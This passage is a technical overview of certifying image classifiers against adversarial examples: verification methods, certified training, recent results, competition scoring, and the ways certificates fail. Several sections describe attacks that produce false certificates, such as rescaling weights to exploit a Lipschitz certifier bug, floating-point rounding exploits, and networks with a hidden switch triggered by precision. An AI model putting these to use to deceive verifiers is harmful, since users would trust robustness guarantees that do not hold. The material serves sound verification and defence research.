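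Halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture would produce 2 to the power of 3,072 parts, far too many to check. Verifiers for images therefore usually split the ReLUs instead of the input, as De Palma (2026) explains in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. In one branch the unit's input is at least zero, so the output equals the input. In the other the input is at most zero, so the output is zero. The unit is linear in both branches. But k units whose inputs could have either sign can lead to 2 to the power of k branches, so the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. De Palma limited his verifier to 600 seconds per image.

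### Linear bounds

Interval arithmetic discards how a unit's output depends on the input x. Linear bound propagation keeps some of this dependence by enclosing each unit between two straight lines and carrying their formulas through the network. In the first small network, x is never negative, so both units output exactly x, the formulas cancel, and the method gives m = 0.5 without any splitting.

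Linear bounds become loose when a unit's input could have either sign. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 instead. ReLU(x) then lies below the line (x + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends, and above the line x/2. With the lower line for the first unit and the upper line for the second,

m ≥ x/2 − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = 0.

This bound is tighter than the −0.5 from interval arithmetic, but it still doesn't prove robustness. It also depends on the choice of lower line. The flat line at 0 also lies below ReLU(x), but using it would lower the bound to −0.5 again. Splitting at zero gives a proof, because both units output 0 on one side and x on the other, and m = 0.5 on both sides.

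Better bounds take more computation. According to Li and colleagues, for a network of l layers with w units each, the computation grows in proportion to lw² for interval arithmetic and lw³ for linear bounds.

Linear bounds still treat units separately once x is fixed. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang give an example with two units, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where both inputs lie between −ε and ε. The sum of the two outputs never exceeds 2ε, but the linear bounds allow 3ε. Their method adds constraints on products of the units' values, which rule out some combinations that no input can produce, but it takes much more compute.

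### An exact encoding

Tjeng and colleagues avoid the looseness altogether by describing each ReLU exactly. Let s be the unit's input and t its output, and suppose that s lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. They add a switch b that must be 0 or 1, and require:

- t ≥ s
- t ≥ 0
- t ≤ u · b
- t ≤ s − l(1 − b).

If b = 1, the last line becomes t ≤ s. Together with the first line, this gives t = s, and the second line then requires s ≥ 0. If b = 0, the third line becomes t ≤ 0, so t = 0, and the first line requires s ≤ 0. The four constraints therefore allow only the ReLU's true output. If b could take any value between 0 and 1, they would also allow everything between the ReLU and the straight line above it, as in the linear relaxation.

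The verifier combines these constraints with the network's weighted sums and the limits on the input, and adds the condition that some wrong label scores higher than the correct one. It gives them all to a mixed-integer solver, a program that handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Any solution includes an adversarial example, an x′ in B(x) that the network mislabels. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the proof is a certificate that B(x) contains no adversarial example, apart from a possible exact tie. Because the constraints match the network exactly, the verifier must eventually produce either an adversarial example or a certificate, given enough time and exact arithmetic. A time limit makes it incomplete in practice, although a longer limit will settle more images.

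The solver is a branch-and-bound program that branches on the switches, so removing switches saves a lot of time. A unit needs no switch if its input can't be negative, because then t = s, or if its input can't be positive, because then t = 0. Tjeng and colleagues first estimate each unit's range with interval arithmetic, then run slower, more accurate calculations only for units whose sign is still unknown. For one MNIST network at an ε of 0.1, this took an average of 3.52 seconds per image, and for at least half of the images the solver didn't have to search any branches. When they calculated the ranges for all possible images instead of only those close to the original, the average rose to 57.96 seconds.

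### Lipschitz bounds

If a function has Lipschitz constant K, moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most K · d. So if the margin has Lipschitz constant K and equals m on the original image, it stays above zero for every change smaller than m/K. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) certifies images this way, with distance measured by the ℓ2 norm. Once K is known, a certificate requires only the network's ordinary output and a division.

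The usual way to find K is to multiply the constants of the layers, but the product can be much too large. The first small network copies x to two units (constant √2), applies the ReLUs (constant 1), and subtracts one output from the other (constant √2), so the product is 2. With a margin of 0.5 at x = 0.5, the certificate covers changes smaller than 0.25. But this network's margin never changes, so the smallest valid K is 0 and the claim is true at any distance.

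Hu and colleagues lose much less because they build the network from parts with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product of the constants stays 1 however many layers there are. Many of these parts are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. The restriction also makes the networks harder to train well, and earlier versions did poorly on ImageNet. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet labels at an ℓ2 radius of 1, widening the layers from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%.

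### Randomized smoothing

The methods so far calculate with the network's weights. Randomized smoothing only needs to run the network, so it works for very large ones. It replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one, which adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the original on each copy, and returns the most common label.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Moving the original image a short distance moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so p can't fall by much. Write p as Φ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A move of ℓ2 distance d can lower p to Φ(t − d/σ) at worst. The label is safe as long as this is above one half, so the smoothed classifier keeps its label within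 a radius of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general form of the theorem, which replaces σ · Φ⁻¹(p) with (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where p is the top label's probability and q is the runner-up's. The two expressions are equal if the runner-up gets all the remaining probability.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a real network, so the tester has to estimate it. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies get the label "cat". The true p may be below 0.9, so the tester uses a lower bound. With 99.9% confidence, p is at least about 0.89, which gives a radius of about 0.61. If all 10,000 copies had got the label "cat", the lower bound would still be only 0.9993, for a radius of about 1.6.

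The certificate therefore holds with probability 1 − α, where α is the chance that the tester overestimates p from the sample. Hedayatnia and colleagues set α to 0.001, so up to ten wrong certificates may be expected among 10,000 inputs. The actual number is probably lower, because an overestimate of p only matters if it pushes the claimed radius past the true one. Ten wrong certificates would change certified accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, which is usually negligible. But a tester who needs 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 certificates are correct should set α to one in ten million for each.

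The ordinary network must classify noisy inputs accurately, or p will be low and the radius small. Hedayatnia and colleagues put a diffusion denoiser in front of it and train the network on noise chosen to make the denoiser's errors as harmful as possible. Similar denoisers have failed badly as purification defences. Here the guarantee holds even if the denoiser is poor, because the theorem applies to any classifier, but the votes are then more divided and the certified radius is smaller.

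The theorem describes the result of an infinite vote. A real system has to vote with a finite number of copies, and may abstain if the result is close.

### Training networks to be easier to certify

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst point an attack finds, while certified training lowers a loss calculated from a verifier's bound on the margin. Since the bound covers the whole perturbation set, this loss is at least as high as the true worst-case loss, and training can reduce it by making the network more robust or by making the bound tighter.

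The first small network shows the second effect. With two labels, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The true margin of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.47, but the interval bound of −0.5 gives 0.97. Training can reduce the larger loss by shrinking the weights on the two ReLUs to zero, which leaves m = 0.5. The network's outputs stay the same, but interval arithmetic now gives the true margin. Ordinary and adversarial training don't penalize units that cancel, so they would not drive this change.

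Raghunathan and colleagues compared three MNIST networks at an ε of 0.1. One came from training against the bound from a linear relaxation, one from training against a bound based on gradients, and one from training with PGD attacks. The table gives the share of images on which an attack succeeded, and the share that each verification method failed to certify:

| Training | Attack succeeds | Linear relaxation fails | Gradient bound fails | Semidefinite relaxation fails |
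| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear relaxation | 18% | 22% | 93% | 20% |
| Gradient bound | 15% | 97% | 35% | 20% |
| PGD attacks | 9% | 100% | not given | 18% |

The linear relaxation and the gradient bound each worked fairly well on the network trained against it, but hardly at all on the network trained against the other bound. Certified training had fitted each of these two networks to one kind of proof. The semidefinite relaxation, the paper's own method, worked on all three networks.

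That 2018 experiment used small networks, but more recent work shows the same effect with much stronger verifiers. De Palma trained two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design for an ε of 2/255, one with adversarial training and one with certified training guided by the first. Their accuracies under AutoAttack were close, at 73.26% and 70.71%. But his verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images for the adversarially trained network, compared with 64.4% for the other.

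The certified network had lower ordinary accuracy than the adversarially trained one, at 81.55% compared with 88.23%. At an ε of 8/255, the figures were 55.13% and 78.16%. Certified training rules out many accurate networks just because their bounds are loose.

Surprisingly, training with the loose interval bounds usually produces better networks than training with tighter linear bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites the explanation that tighter relaxations make the loss less smooth and so harder to minimize. The leading methods now combine a loss from an attack with a loss from interval bounds. The paper's method, AD-CERT, uses an attack loss that trains the network to give the same probabilities on an attacked image as a second, adversarially trained network gives on the original.

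A separate verifier checks the finished network, so the certificates are no weaker even though the mixed loss isn't a bound on anything. But the balance between the loss's two parts matters. As Melis and colleagues reduced the weight of the interval part on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

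### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

These are recent results for the main methods. All the methods are from 2025 or 2026 except SortNet, an older Lipschitz network that Melis and colleagues include for comparison.

| Dataset | Norm and ε | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Method | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 65.08% | 79.21% | AD-CERT, with branch and bound | Melis and colleagues |
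| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 35.84% | 53.69% | AD-CERT, with branch and bound | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 40.39% | 54.84% | SortNet | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 73.2% | 85.0% | Lipschitz | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 81.7% | 92.7% | Lipschitz, with generated training images | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 62.8% | 75.2% | Smoothing, 500 images | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
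| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 1 | 46.6% | 75.2% | Smoothing, 500 images | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 14.12% | 28.62% | Certified training, with branch and bound | De Palma |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 41.2% | 57.0% | Lipschitz | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | 74% | 79% | Smoothing, 100 images | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% | Lipschitz | Hu and colleagues |
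| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 64% | 79% | Smoothing, 100 images | Hedayatnia and colleagues |

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ rows are not comparable. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, far outside a certificate with a radius of 36/255, or 0.14. The difference is larger for ImageNet because the images have more values. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, a change of 4/255 to every value has an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1. A certificate with a radius of 1 doesn't cover a change of even 1/255 to every value. So the 64% on ImageNet doesn't establish robustness at the max-norm limit that RobustBench uses.

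At an ℓ2 radius of 1 on ImageNet, smoothing certifies nearly three times as many images as the best Lipschitz network in the table. Sampling error can't explain this gap, even though the 95% margin of error with 100 images is about 9 points. Some of the lead probably comes from the large pretrained models that smoothing can use. However, the Lipschitz certificates have no α and don't need thousands of runs per image.

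For max-norm perturbations of 8/255, SortNet beats AD-CERT by 4.55 points. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this size. At 2/255, AD-CERT beats SortNet, which certifies only 56.94%.

The choice of test images also matters. De Palma's 14.12% on the reduced ImageNet is an average over six training runs. For one of those networks, the first 500 test images gave 5.6%.

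### What failure to certify means

A verifier can fail to certify an image because the image has an adversarial example, because the bound is too loose, or because the verifier ran out of time. The failure alone therefore doesn't refute the claim that the network is robust on that image. A certified accuracy of 35.84% doesn't mean that the other 64.16% of images have adversarial examples.

Raghunathan and colleagues tested two relaxations on the same network, trained with PGD attacks, at the same ε. The linear relaxation certified none of the images, and the semidefinite relaxation certified 82%. So at least 82% of the pointwise claims were true, although the linear relaxation could not prove any of them.

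A verifier's failure to certify an image can still be evidence that the image is not robust, and this evidence is stronger when the verifier certifies a larger share of robust images. Suppose a reader is 50% confident that an image is robust. If the verifier certifies 95% of robust images, its failure should lower that confidence to about 5%. If it certifies only 10% of them, confidence should fall only to about 47%. The linear relaxation in that experiment certified none of the robust images, so its failures carried no information about which images were robust.

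A complete verifier can refute a robustness claim only by returning an adversarial example, which anyone can check in the same way as one found by an attack.

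## When a certified input turns out to have a counterexample

A certificate and a counterexample can't both be right if they concern the same classifier, image and perturbation set. If checks confirm the counterexample, the problem is in the certificate. Either its proof contains an error, or the proof is correct but applies to something else, such as the network in exact arithmetic instead of the program that a computer runs.

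One false certificate also casts doubt on every other certificate from the same verifier. Suppose a verifier certifies 9,000 of 10,000 images and an attack then refutes 20 of the certificates. Until somebody finds the cause, there is no proven lower bound on robust accuracy. Subtracting the 20 refuted certificates would give 89.8%, but the attack may have missed other false ones.

### Certificates for a different image

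A certificate and a counterexample sometimes only appear to conflict. Many certifiers have no access to the correct label, so they prove only that the predicted label stays the same near an image. An attacker can therefore look for an altered image that gets both a wrong label and its own certificate. Ghiasi and colleagues did this in 2020, and the result is usually called a spoofed certificate.

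Suppose a photograph of a cat has a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5. An attacker makes an altered version at an ℓ2 distance of 10, which the classifier labels "guacamole", also with a certified radius of 0.5. Both certificates can be true because they cover sets that don't overlap. Spoofed certificates like the second one therefore don't refute the original certificate, but they show that a certified label can be wrong. A user who receives only the altered image can't tell from its certificate that somebody has tampered with it.

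### A Lipschitz constant of zero

Genuine conflicts often come from programming errors. A Lipschitz certifier accepts an image if its margin is greater than K · ε, so a bug that makes K too small can produce false certificates.

Very small weights can cause this. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the margin

m = 10¹² · ReLU(10¹² · ReLU(10⁻²⁴ · x)) − 0.5.

The three weights cancel, so m = x − 0.5 and the true K is 1. At x = 0.6 the margin is 0.1, so a correct certificate covers only changes smaller than 0.1. At x = 0.4 the margin is −0.1 and the label is wrong.

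Suppose a program finds each layer's constant by squaring the weights, adding the squares and taking the square root. The square of 10⁻²⁴ is 10⁻⁴⁸. In single precision, the common 32-bit number format, the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds 10⁻⁴⁸ to zero. The product of the three constants becomes 0 × 10¹² × 10¹² = 0, and the check becomes 0.1 > 0, which is true for every ε. So the program certifies every input with a positive margin, at any radius.

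In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found a certifier that computed Lipschitz constants of zero for models with very small weights. Leino and colleagues had written the certifier for networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants. Tobler and colleagues found a separate bug that affected small weights, and showed how an attacker could exploit it. They trained an MNIST network with no protection against attacks and an accuracy of 98.45%. They then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer, which leaves the true Lipschitz constants essentially unchanged.

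After enough rounds, the certifier computed constants that were far too small and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so the network's robust accuracy was at most about 13%. A certified accuracy above a properly checked accuracy under attack always means there is an error somewhere.

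A third flaw was that the certifier accepted any output whose scores were all equal, at every ε, although the smallest change could break the tie. An attacker who knows the network can search for an input that produces equal scores, and Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for models on three datasets.

Even a program without bugs could underestimate K, because the method estimated the size of each layer's effect by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below.

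### The exact network and the running program

Most verifiers analyze a network in exact arithmetic, but computers usually run networks in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds the result of each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in exact arithmetic and in double precision (64 bits). In single precision it is 0, because that format can't store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly and the computer rounds it to 2²⁴.

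Suppose that a network's margin is (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴) − 0.5 for every image. A verifier using exact arithmetic gets 0.5 and certifies every image, while a program running the network in single precision gets −0.5 and mislabels every image. The program's counterexamples are real, but they don't contradict the certificates, which apply only to the exact network.

Jia and Rinard (2021) exploited a difference of this kind. Szász and colleagues note that this attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions. Zombori and colleagues (2021) instead exploited errors in the verifier's own arithmetic, fooling a complete verifier whose mixed-integer solver also computes in floating point. If the margin were 0.5 − (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴), a solver that rounded away the 1 would compute 0.5 and find no adversarial example, although the exact margin is −0.5. The proof would then be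 wrong even about the exact network.

Both of these attacks used specially built models or inputs, but Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked unmodified ones. Their targets included linear classifiers, for which the exact certified radius is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. If the score is 1 and the length is √2, the true radius is 0.70710678…, but a computer that keeps seven digits rounds it up to 0.7071068. A change of length 0.70710679 is inside the computed radius but outside the true one, so it can alter the label.

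The gap is too narrow for ordinary PGD to find. Jin and colleagues worked out the direction in which the label changes soonest, moved to the edge of the computed radius, and tried many neighbouring floating-point values. They counted successes under two rules. The weaker rule required the length of the change to be within the radius when computed in floating point, which can round the length down. The stricter rule required a guaranteed upper limit on the length to be within the radius.

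With the weaker rule, the attack succeeded on more than 50% of random linear classifiers, on up to 23% of MNIST images for a linear classifier and on up to 15% for a neural network. With the stricter rule, the rates were lower but above zero. Only successes under the stricter rule are certain to lie in the certified set, so they are better evidence of false certificates.

These attacks work at the very edge of each image's largest certified radius. A paper that reports certified accuracy at one fixed ε is less vulnerable to them, because many of its images have a certified radius well above ε.

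Szász and colleagues showed that an attacker can make the problem much worse by designing a network to exploit it. Their networks contain a hidden switch triggered by the precision or order of the computer's operations, so they behave normally in most settings but change their answers in one the attacker has chosen. A verifier that analyses only the exact network can't detect this, and every verifier they tested failed. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs.

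### How the verification competition settles disputes

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each tool receives a network and a property, such as a pointwise robustness claim, and tries to prove or refute it within a time limit. The 2026 rules give 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −150 for a wrong one (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). A tool needs 15 correct answers to make up for one mistake, so guessing raises its expected score only if the chance of being right is above 93.75%.

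The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the second must produce a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. They penalise the first tool if the counterexample is valid and the second if it isn't.

A false proof therefore incurs no penalty if no tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for an entire benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network. No other tool refuted any of them, but they later turned out to be unsound. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, trace such an error to an external solver, which could report that no adversarial example existed when some should have. The team behind a rival tool, α,β-CROWN, had discovered the problem.

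The 2026 results on the vision transformer benchmark need a similar check. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN, the next best, proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Its proofs may all be correct, but it finished tenth overall, and the competition's scoring doesn't distinguish a much better verifier from an unsound one when no counterexample is found.

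Even a counterexample can be hard to judge near the boundary between two labels. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that some counterexamples worked on one type of hardware and failed on another because of rounding. They scored the competition twice, once with exact checks and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The table gives the number of wrong answers in the main track, including claimed violations without a valid counterexample:

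| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agate | did not enter | did not enter | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | did not enter | did not enter | 14 |
| ACT | did not enter | did not enter | 10 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 495 | 1,135 |

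The tolerance added 433 wrong answers in 2025, and the tools' combined count of accepted proofs fell by 433, so every added error was a proof that the organisers had accepted under the exact check. Some of these proofs may still be correct. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance changes the problem, because a property can hold exactly and fail once the limits are slightly looser. The proof and the counterexample are then both correct, but for different statements.

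In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the input limits and checked the outputs with one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the required violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still received its points, but nobody could use that counterexample to penalise a proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because that software also rounds.

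Most of the 1,135 wrong answers in 2026 probably weren't false proofs. Agate, an early version of a new tool, accounts for 955 of them. On a benchmark where the other tools proved 45 properties and refuted 17, Agate proved none and received 17 penalties. A tool is unlikely to issue false proofs for exactly the 17 false properties and no proofs for the true ones, so Agate more likely reported violations correctly but didn't supply valid counterexamples. The published totals don't separate the two kinds of error, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of false certificates.

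### Hiding counterexamples from verifiers

A more direct test is to give a verifier a claim known to be false. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) does this with 26 networks containing 206 planted counterexamples. These had to be counterexamples that attacks would miss, because many verifiers run a quick attack first and begin the proof only if it fails. Zimmermann and colleagues, by contrast, had planted adversarial examples to test whether attacks could find them.

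For half of the training images, they chose a random altered version within the perturbation set and a random wrong label for it. They then trained the network towards two conflicting goals:

- It should give each planted image its wrong label, but only by a small margin, since a large margin would make the image easier for an attack to find.
- It should resist PGD on all the training images. To stop new training from undoing old progress, they trained on altered images from several recent rounds at once.

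After training, the researchers discarded any planted image that the network labelled correctly and any case where a stronger attack found a counterexample. Half of the images had no planted counterexample, so a developer couldn't pass the test by having the tool refuse every claim.

A verifier that certifies an image with a planted counterexample must be wrong, even if no other tool can refute the certification. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. But a verifier that passes may still have bugs that these 26 networks don't trigger.

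VNN-COMP 2026 included a 60-property version proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. Their tool answered 59 correctly and one incorrectly, for 590 − 150 = 440 points. Vibecheck answered only 53, all correctly, and won with 530 points. NeuralSAT received eight penalties. CORA proved 14 properties and gave no answer on the rest, as a sound but incomplete verifier should when it can't find a counterexample.

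### Outward rounding

Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a fixed safety margin from every certified radius does not guarantee protection against rounding errors, because the error grows with the number of input values and operations. In their experiments the errors ranged from about 10⁻¹³ to 10³, and some attacks still succeeded with the radius reduced by 0.1.

One recommended remedy is interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example with the margin (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴) − 0.5, single precision can't store 2²⁴ + 1, so the verifier uses the range from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2. Subtracting 2²⁴ leaves a range from 0 to 2, so the margin lies between −0.5 and 1.5. Because that range includes negative values, the verifier correctly does not certify the input.

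This still assumes that the verifier and the program add the numbers in the same order. If the verifier computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, no rounding occurs and it gets exactly 1, so the margin is 0.5 and it certifies the input. A program that adds in the original order still gets a margin of −0.5. Szász and colleagues note that computers that do many operations in parallel may even change the order between runs, and they know of no verifier that is sound in that setting.

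### Proofs that another program can check

Outward rounding doesn't protect against bugs. To catch them, the verifier can write out a proof of each answer for a separate, simpler program to check. The table of four quarters in the previous section is a small example of such a proof. A checker only has to confirm that the quarters cover the whole range and that each bound is correct. A bug in how the verifier chose the quarters could therefore leave an input uncertified, but it couldn't produce a false certificate.

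The checker must itself be correct, and it must check a statement about the right network. A proof about exact arithmetic establishes nothing about a program that rounds. Zhou and colleagues add that each existing proof format is specific to one verifier, so it can't be used to test most other tools. The 2025 and 2026 VNN-COMP reports both describe requiring proofs from verifiers as a longer-term goal for the competition.

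### Certifiers with verified code

Tobler and colleagues instead proved that their certifier's code is correct. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks whether a program meets a formal specification. Their certifier computes with exact fractions and approaches each Lipschitz constant from above, so stopping early can only make the estimate too large. The proof rules out all three flaws they found in the earlier certifier. It relies on Dafny and on the specification, which describes a network that runs in exact arithmetic.

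Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested that last assumption on three networks in single precision. Lipschitz certifiers usually overestimate K, but this didn't leave enough room to absorb the rounding. Murray stopped searching each network after finding 30 counterexamples to the verified certifier's certificates. The radii were tiny, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 16-bit arithmetic they rose to between about 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³.

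He then searched for counterexamples that would matter to a user, using ordinary test images, whole pixel values and the standard ε for each network, and found none. For honestly trained networks like these, programming errors seem to be a much greater danger than rounding. The bug in the earlier certifier had produced thousands of false certificates.

A dishonest supplier can alter a network so that a verified certifier approves inputs that have counterexamples. Murray showed this by adding a million to the output of every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and making the next layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but single-precision numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes most of the fine detail before the subtraction. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images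 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. Similar changes to a Fashion MNIST network (small pictures of clothing) and a CIFAR-10 network gave 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. His search may have missed others.

Using a larger K wouldn't help, because K · ε shrinks to zero as ε does, while rounding can move an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's certifier therefore keeps the exact network's K and requires the margin to exceed K · ε plus a separate allowance for rounding, which covers every input in B(x). This check rejected every certificate that he had refuted. It reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where more precise measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss. It still takes only milliseconds per image.

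The guarantee assumes a standard form of rounding and activation functions such as ReLU that add no rounding error, which excludes smooth functions such as the sigmoid. Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but took some standard facts about matrices as axioms. He developed the proofs with AI tools and reviewed the definitions, axioms and main theorems himself. Rocq can check every step of a proof, no matter who wrote it, but only a person can judge whether the theorem describes the real system. The certifier he ran in the experiments is a separate Python program with no proof of correctness, so it could still contain the kind of bug that Tobler and colleagues found in the earlier certifier.

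## Reading the gap between attack and proof

An undecided input either has an adversarial example that the attacks missed or is robust but hasn't been proved so. The two bounds don't show how many inputs are of each kind. Finding out requires settling each input individually, as Tjeng and colleagues did for several small networks.

One of these is the MNIST network with a robust accuracy of exactly 95.62% at an ε of 0.1. PGD found errors on 411 of the 10,000 test images, including the 189 that the network mislabels without any change. The best earlier certificates left 582 images unproved, so 582 − 411 = 171 were undecided. The complete verifier found adversarial examples for 27 of these and proved the other 144 robust, which brought total failures to 438.

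The table gives the same count for other MNIST networks that they settled completely. Each row is a separate network.

| Trained against | ε | Failures found by PGD | No earlier certificate | Undecided | Had an adversarial example | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD attacks | 0.1 | 903 | 1,541 | 638 | 71 (11%) | 567 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.1 | 411 | 582 | 171 | 27 (16%) | 144 |
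| Linear relaxation | 0.2 | 954 | 1,750 | 796 | 114 (14%) | 682 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.3 | 2,270 | 3,503 | 1,233 | 309 (25%) | 924 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.4 | 3,922 | 6,249 | 2,327 | 976 (42%) | 1,351 |

Weak attacks and weak proofs both contributed to every gap, in proportions that varied too much for a rule of thumb. At an ε of 0.4, the network's accuracy under attack was 60.78%, its certified accuracy was 37.51% and its true accuracy was 51.02%. Its obscurity to PGD (accuracy under attack minus true accuracy) was therefore 9.76 percentage points, compared with 0.27 for the network with 171 undecided images.

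PGD missed more at larger ε partly because its success depended on how far each image was from its nearest adversarial example. Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by this distance. PGD with one random start did very well when the distance was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as the distance approached ε. They point out that a developer could therefore make a network look robust by training it to have adversarial examples at distances just under ε. These were 2017 attacks, and AutoAttack would probably have found some of the 976.

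The size of a gap also depends on the software. For the network with 438 failures, Tjeng and colleagues replaced their commercial solver with a free one, GLPK, and kept everything else the same. The verifier then found only 350 failures and left 730 images unproved, a gap of 380 images. With the commercial solver, the same network had no undecided images.

### A gap that stayed open

For another MNIST network with a single hidden layer of 500 units, even the commercial solver often ran out of time. At an ε of 0.1, it found 1,436 failures and left 3,081 images unproved, including those failures, so robust accuracy was between 69.19% and 85.64%.

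An older verifier had certified 372 of the 1,645 undecided images. Certificates from different sound verifiers can be combined for each image, just as counterexamples from different attacks can, so the lower bound rises to 72.91%. The semidefinite relaxation described earlier may raise it further. Raghunathan and colleagues tested it on a network that seems to be the same one, since an older certificate failed on 35% of images in their test and on 34.77% here. In their test, the semidefinite relaxation failed on only 20%. If the networks and test images match, more than 1,000 of the 1,645 undecided images were robust.

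Tjeng and colleagues also changed the network by setting the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and the smallest 25% in its second to zero, then scaling up the rest. Ordinary error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the bounds on robust accuracy became 81.74% and 84.97%. These bounds don't apply to the original network, which may be slightly more robust. Still, a developer who can choose either network gets a much better guarantee from the pruned one.

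### The nearest adversarial example

Researchers can look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, instead of fixing ε. An attack gives an upper bound on the size of this change, and a verifier gives a lower bound.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, found the true distance to the nearest adversarial example for an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units. They ran 90 searches, trying to turn each of ten images into each of the nine other digits. Each search began with an adversarial example from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to look for small changes. Reluplex, a complete verifier, then checked whether a closer one existed, and repeated the check at new distances until it had located the minimum to within 0.001.

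In the max norm, the attack's distances were within 12% of the true minimum on average. But in many cases the true distance was 30% or 40% lower than the attack's, so the attack's distance was 43% to 67% too large. The average covers only the searches that finished, which were 38 of 90 for the ordinary network and 81 of 90 for an adversarially trained version, and the gap may have been different for the rest.

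In the worst cases, gradient descent started in the wrong direction and stopped at a local minimum. A small first step towards the true nearest adversarial example would have fixed this, but random first steps didn't help much. Images that were hard to attack for one target digit were often hard for others too, so several failed attempts can share one cause.

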